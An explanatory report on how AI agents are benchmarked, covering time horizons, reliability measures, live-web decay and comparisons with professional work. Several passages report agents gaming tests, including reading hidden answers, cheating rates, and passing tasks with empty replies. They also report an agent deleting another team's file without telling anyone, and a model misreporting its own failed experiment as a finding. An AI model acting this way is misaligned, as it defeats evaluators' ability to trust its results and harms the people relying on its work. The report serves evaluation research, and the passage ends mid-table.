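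The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

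The shape of the curve also affects the horizons. A logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which tend to flatten it, lengthening the 50% horizon and shortening the 80% one. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Some of the gap between the two horizons may therefore come from the choice of curve rather than from the agents.

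Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes a human is an even scale of its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

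The human times also contain errors. METR averages only successful attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much better than the evidence for any one model's horizon, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

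### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In METR's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In some runs, it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

METR normally flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, a language model and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs, and METR has to decide how to score the ones they confirm.

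| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR wrote that it did not consider any of these numbers "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours.

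Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It solves the task once without cheating, fails once without cheating, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 1/6 (17%) if cheating counts as failure, 1/2 (50%) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 5/6 (83%) if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent, behaving as it normally does, finishes the task by permitted means. Most people who use an agent need to know this, since a program that passes a test only because the agent found the answer key is useless to them. But the score may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task in some of the runs where it cheated. If OpenAI trained a later version to cheat less, its horizon could rise without any improvement in its skill, which is a problem for an evaluator trying to find out whether a model has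 become dangerous.

Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent can get a passing grade by any means. This is also defensible, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and an agent that can do it may be able to do the same to a company's systems. The score is also the one an evaluator would have published without looking for cheating. But it makes no sense as a length of time. A task may take a person 20 hours to solve and one hour to cheat on, so an agent that cheats has not shown that it can do 20 hours of work.

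Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated is meant to estimate its ability when it doesn't cheat. This works if the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others, as it might if it cheated at random. It doesn't work if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the discarded runs are then the ones it was likely to fail. In the example, the agent's success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on how it would have done in the four discarded runs, and 50% is only a guess within that range.

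Leaving runs out also removes evidence about long tasks, where METR has the least. If an agent cheats in all six attempts at a task, the task disappears from the analysis. METR reports that this happened to several informative long tasks. The short tasks that remain can't replace them. With b set to 1 for illustration, an agent with a 71-hour horizon would succeed on 98.6% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon would succeed on 99.6%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference. On 16-hour tasks, the same two agents would succeed 82% and 94% of the time, but METR has few tasks of that length even before it discards any.

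Counting cheating as failure is the best of the three choices if only one score is published, because it at least describes something the agent did. But it isn't a safe lower limit, since any cheating the reviewers missed still counts as success. A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR had already revised or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were easy to cheat on. It also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator could make the rules clearer and see whether the three estimates move closer together.

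METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

Other evaluators face the same problem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, wants evaluators to develop and standardise ways to find and prevent it.

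### When the model declines the task

An agent can also leave a task undone because its maker's safeguards block it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it screened prompts with classifiers, programs that flagged those about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt on to Opus 4.8.

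Evaluators handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, at 75.14% with the substitute answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

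Neither GPQA score shows how much science Fable 5 knows, but each is useful to some users. The lower score is closer to the experience of a biologist whose software has no fallback, because that biologist gets nothing when the model refuses. The higher score is a better guide for a biologist using Anthropic's app, who still gets an answer, even though that score partly measures Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

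| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| All tasks, including those passed to Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not reported |

Leaving tasks out matters less here than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An evaluator comparing models can score them all on the same remaining tasks, so any change in difficulty affects every model. A time horizon is supposed to be an absolute quantity, so using the same tasks for every model doesn't correct it. The comparison still covers only the subjects that the classifiers allow.

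Evaluators can miss refusals, although these should be easier to count than cheating because nobody has to work out whether one took place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, which would change the score even if the model stayed the same.

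### Cheating as a score of its own

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the three treatments by reporting cheating separately from success. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

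| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to the choice of scenarios. The small gaps near the top mean much less, because if GPT-6.2 Sol cheated 7.5 percentage points more often than Astra in just one scenario, that would explain the whole difference between them. An average of about 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and hardly ever in the other 24. A company would much prefer the second model if it knew which scenario to avoid.

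Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than METR does. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. That is closer to the misconduct in the simulated vending business than to cheating on an exam, so an evaluator can't use Gray Swan's cheating rates to correct a time horizon. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far more often in peralice's test.

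A low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent is good at its tasks, either. The agent that passed airline tasks by sending empty replies would have a cheating rate of 0%. The rate is useful only alongside a measure of how much work the agent completes without cheating.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

METR published the successor to its exhausted task suite in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities at work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that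 the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but most of the human times for these tasks are estimates. This is hard to avoid because timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks is expensive, and some of them will fail or give up.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed an AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the results. A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar". Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", but the staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few open-ended tasks, so they reveal little about how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

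How far these horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The projections were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

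Naam converted other benchmark scores into projected horizons instead of running the models on METR's tasks, so some of the gap could be a conversion error. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and METR found that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole instead of by an automatic check. A manager who reads that an agent can do a week's work should first ask whether a program could check the result.

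## Repeating tasks under changed conditions

A company that uses an agent will give it the same kind of task many times, in different words, including when a server is slow or the buttons on a website have moved. A benchmark score from one run under one set of conditions is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle this variation.

Even when conditions stay the same, agents with the same average success rate can differ in how often they repeat a success. An agent that always solves the same 60% of a benchmark's tasks has a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of about 8%.

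Outcome consistency is a related measure that also gives credit for failing predictably. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, it equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because p is 1 or 0 on every task, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

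Real agents fall between these extremes. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 emergencies in a simulated cockpit. A run succeeded only if the agent reached every goal without breaking a safety rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 59.4% of its runs and Qwen 3.7 Max in 58.9%. Their pass^3 scores, the share of emergencies in which all three runs succeeded, were 42.5% for Gemini and 50.7% for Qwen. If either model had been equally likely to succeed in every emergency, its pass^3 would have been about 20%.

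The two pass^3 scores differ by six tasks, so some of the gap may be luck. Qwen, the more repeatable agent, broke a safety rule in almost 10% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Gemini.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means that it handles changed conditions. Predictability means that its failures can be anticipated, and safety means that they do little harm.

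The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark was the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and the team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
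- The test software made tool calls go wrong with a probability of 20%, for example by simulating a timeout or a server error.
- The software altered the format of the tools and their output, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

None of these changes affects what the agent should do. Robustness is therefore the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9.

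After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records of the runs, looked for broken rules and rated the harm. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range |
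|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
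| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy kept when instructions change | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success got higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
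| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

With only five runs per task, chance inflates the outcome scores, making an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, and even an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they were, because it gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers reported the mistake, and a task that an agent solves four times out of five now scores 0.36.

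### Better calibration, little gain in consistency

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one reliability score. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over two years of model releases, reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

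Recent models clearly break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. They are also better calibrated, especially Claude models.

However, a better calibration score doesn't always mean that an agent is better at judging which of its answers are wrong. An agent that always reports 100% certainty gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so the score rises whenever the agent solves more tasks. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80.0% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for calibration, the same score it would have got by always reporting certainty. Its discrimination score was 0.54, barely better than guessing which of its answers were wrong. Another agent solved 74.6% of its tasks and scored 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person would do better with this second agent, even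 though it solves fewer tasks.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Consistency improved little on either benchmark. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

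Another reason may be that weak agents fail consistently. The tracker's least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that solved 71.1% scored 0.71. Outcome consistency is therefore useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, but misleading when reported without accuracy. Consistency also depends on the tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

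Most agents coped well with faults and altered formats, but some lost a good deal of accuracy when the instructions were reworded. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the real program works the same way, only about one fault in ten reaches the agent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%), or roughly 2% of its tool calls. A score near 1 would then be weak evidence that an agent can handle serious server problems.

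### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of the reliability score, because an average can hide rare disasters. They describe an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity, which comes to 0.99 if catastrophic harm has a severity of 1. Averaging that score with the other dimensions would raise the agent's reliability score. They propose treating any fall in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

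The safety score still combines two different risks. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as the one that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks. A bank would much prefer the first agent, so it should look at compliance and harm separately.

### Objections and limits

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure, even though an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They point out that today's agents are far from perfect, and that until they are, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents do. This is right, but the possible difference shrinks as accuracy rises, so measuring consistency separately adds little on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved. An agent that solves 60% of tasks can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.04, whereas one that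 solves 95% can't fall below 0.81.

An agent can also be too consistent. One that suggests the same ten ideas at every brainstorming session would score well but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the measures or drop the ones that don't suit their work. That is sensible, but it means the overall reliability score can't rank agents for everybody.

The study covers only two benchmarks, and an AI judge assessed safety. The team set the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero where the models allowed it. Agents that work best at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

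The most serious limitation is that the team used only one harness for each benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench jumped partly because of a new harness, according to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, and reliability could change just as much. A company that runs GPT-5.5 in its own harness can't assume that the published consistency scores apply, and would have to repeat the runs itself.

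The Princeton team also found that its agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they could open and on public websites. It blocked access to both before producing the final results. Repeating the tasks would not have exposed this problem, as with the agent that sent empty replies.

### Events that don't wait for the agent

Real work includes events that happen partway through a task, such as a colleague's reply. The changed conditions in the Princeton tests did not include such events, but the simulated vending business did, because rivals reacted to an agent's prices. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around them at Meta. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model computes its next action, and messages can arrive during that time.

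Some of the 1,120 scenarios test adaptability. In one, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend replies suggesting another property or time. Others test timing. The agent might have to message the colleagues the user is meeting to ask who will order the taxi, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

The grader compares the agent's actions with a list of the changes that a correct run would make. Each change must have the right details, come after any step it depends on and, where timing matters, happen within an allowed time window. The agent fails if it misses one. It can look things up any number of times, because reading changes nothing. On 450 runs labelled by people, this grader matched the human labels 98% of the time. A language model grading without these rules matched them only 72% of the time,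 and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

Froger and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't indicate what agents can do at the end of 2026. They still show how the ranking of models can change when time counts. The table gives success rates for GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning and for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking.

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Adaptability | Timing | Average of all seven categories |
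|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 34.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at almost everything but worse at meeting deadlines. When Froger and colleagues excluded the time models spent generating answers, scores on the timing tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 could often work out what to do and when, but took too long to respond.

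A user who needs a taxi cares only about the 0%, since a correct order that comes too late is no help. A developer deciding what to fix also needs the 34.4%, because it shows that faster servers or less deliberation would solve part of the problem. Speed also depends on the company that hosts the model, so a timing score can change even if the model doesn't. The 42.1% average shows none of this, so a company choosing an agent for reminders and bookings could easily pick the wrong one by relying on it.

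In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules of the environment change without notice during a run, and the agent has to realise that what it has learned no longer holds. The benchmark measures performance throughout the run, which distinguishes an agent that recovers quickly from one that recovers just before the end.

Simulated events have their own weakness because someone has to invent them. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that watch for an event and then act on it, acknowledges that the timing of its events is artificial and that its websites are simplified copies of popular ones. An agent that handles one message at a time the designers chose may still struggle when three arrive at once.

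### What ageing websites did to the scores

Evaluators can avoid inventing changes by testing agents on the live web. WebVoyager, a popular live-web benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 websites such as Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited every task and found that more than 75 contained fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Many of these tasks became impossible once the dates passed.

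WebVoyager's creators didn't maintain it, so each team that used it made its own repairs. Some moved the dates forward without explaining how. A later date can be harder to book because the agent has to click through more months of a calendar. The makers of the agent Skyvern removed 8 tasks and made others easier, in one case by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of 5. The makers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult.

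These choices could decide which agent looks better. Browser Use reported 89% on its remaining 588 tasks and Skyvern 85.8% on its remaining 635. If each agent had failed every task its makers removed, Browser Use would have scored 81.4% on the full benchmark and Skyvern 84.7%, which reverses their order. This is the harshest assumption, since some of the removed tasks really were impossible, and it ignores Skyvern's easier wording. Still, a three-point lead is not good evidence that one agent is better when the two teams removed different tasks.

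Akkil and colleagues then built a corrected version with 535 tasks. It specifies the website the agent must use, gives human graders written criteria and replaces fixed dates with relative ones. OpenAI's web agent, Operator, scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

Operator's two scores differ by 18 points, but they come from different tests, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to outdated tasks and how much to each of the other differences. The corrected version also replaces easy tasks with harder ones and counts an answer found on another website as a failure. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original tasks barely needed a web agent, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that a simple search agent could pass 51% of WebVoyager. OpenAI had also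 removed an unknown number of tasks. Several members of Akkil's team work for Emergence AI, which makes its own web agent.

Changes to websites can lower scores too. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, because its grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. They estimated that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 can cause, so the estimate assumes that the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

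*WebFovea* (2026) reports similar problems on 100 tasks from another live benchmark. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the website's, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Taking the best result from all its runs, the agent answered about 55 of the 100 tasks correctly, which is roughly three quarters of the tasks unaffected by these problems.

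### Frozen or live

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers freeze the environment on release and avoid relying on websites that change. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks to move beyond fixed environments, because the databases, tools and documents that agents work with keep changing. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote both papers. A changing environment can test how agents cope with change, but it makes results harder to compare than a frozen one does.

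A frozen environment lets an evaluator give two agents the same test a year apart, so a difference in their scores comes from the agents. Over time, however, models learn the published answers, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and the saved websites look less like the ones people use. A live environment stays relevant, but an agent's score may fall between January and July because the agent got worse, a website was redesigned, or more sites began to block automated visitors.

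A live environment isn't a good place to measure how well agents handle change. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites usually change over long periods, so an evaluator would have to wait and keep repeating the experiment. The correct answers may change in the meantime.

Some methods keep live tests usable for longer. Akkil and colleagues write dates as templates, such as "20 days from today", which a program fills in when the test starts. This keeps the task possible and about equally hard. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) asks for information that an agent can find on many websites, so a redesign of any one site matters less. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would let an evaluator see whether the agent was wrong or the answer had changed.

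*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its makers to checking the pages their graders rely on, recording every correction as a new version, and archiving the old versions. Readers can then see exactly which test produced an old score, but they may not be able to rerun it, because an archive of tasks and graders doesn't preserve the websites.

Another approach is to compare only agents tested at about the same time. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes running all of its models in the same time window, on the same 588 WebVoyager tasks, with dates refreshed in the same way. Those models can be compared fairly with each other, but their scores still can't be compared with scores from the year before.

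Generated variants offer some of the benefits of both kinds of environment. *DynaWeave* (2026) takes existing static tasks and adds events partway through, along with rules for checking the result, but keeps the tools and the environment's rules the same. An evaluator can run an agent on both versions of a task and compare the results. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs without the event and 55% with it, the event lowered its success rate by 25 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the extra work the event creates rather than from a failure to adapt. A generator can also produce new variants after models have learned the old ones, but only of the kinds its designers programmed.

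Rabanser and colleagues also call for retesting agents at regular intervals, to see whether their reliability declines as conditions move away from those of the original test. Retesting is much more informative if the evaluator also reruns one unchanged old agent each time. Suppose a new agent scores 70% on a live benchmark in January and the old agent scores 60%. In July, another new agent scores 66% and the old agent scores 53%. The July agent is probably better than the January one despite its lower score, because it leads the old agent by 13 points rather than 10.

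This works only if the old agent stays the same. An evaluator can keep a model with published weights for years, but a company can update or withdraw a model it hosts. The changes to the websites must also have lowered both agents' performance about equally, which the evaluator can check by also running both on a frozen set of tasks.

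## Paid professional work: what counts as matching a human

Much professional work can't be graded against a hidden test or a correct database state. There are many good ways to write a sales quote or make a product video, so evaluators often use a person's work as the standard. Three tests that do this have produced very different results. In February 2026, the best model on OpenAI's GDPval matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons. In July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 16.1% of its freelance projects. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task.

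### Experts compare two pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into the full set of 1,320 tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file.

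OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for human grading. An expert from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work. This takes more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert ranks the model's work as better than or equal to a professional's.

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, at 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Because ties count toward the score, 50% is slightly below human level. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% of their comparisons and score 57%.

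An expert's preference combines several objectives. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 mainly to check its files for layout and formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The win rate is therefore much like a weighted sum in which each expert chooses the weights privately. A company that wants correct calculations might reasonably have preferred GPT-5, even though Claude won more comparisons.

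The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the comparisons were not perfectly blind because Grok's outputs sometimes named Grok. Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version in which Gemini 3 Pro compares the models' outputs. That version can rank models but includes no human work, so it can't show whether any of them matches a professional.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already done, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork. Each of its 240 projects consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). In one project, the agent gets photographs of a set of earbuds and has to make a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours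 on it.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards.

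The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Clark, in *Import AI 464*, reports that by July 2026 the success rate had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The first set of agents often failed in obvious ways. About 46% of their outputs were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupt or unusable files; some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

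The 94.4% agreement between evaluators that Mazeika and colleagues cite is weaker evidence of reliable judgments than it seems, because nearly every output failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the outputs without looking at them would agree about 94% of the time. The team also rechecked every output marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. The evaluators know which version is the human one, so a bias against AI work could lower the scores.

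### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeatedly testing how well AI does tasks that people regularly do at work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October 2026, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt and no human help.

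Epoch graded the models' outputs against requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch considers a task safe to hand over only if a model meets all of them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

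A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A report like that could be well written, with correct calculations, and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

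Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In November, the models reused existing research ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a company can't rely on such a model to decide when its own work is good enough.

The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model learns to do, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over. An evaluator can avoid this by counting retired tasks in a separate total.

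### Winning the comparison and failing the client

The same outputs can look excellent in comparisons with human work and still fail an acceptance test. In an invented example, an agent and a freelancer each write five market reports, and an expert scores each report from 0 to 10, separately for accuracy and presentation.

| Report | Agent: accuracy | Agent: presentation | Freelancer: accuracy | Freelancer: presentation | Higher total |
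|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Agent |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | Agent |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | Agent |
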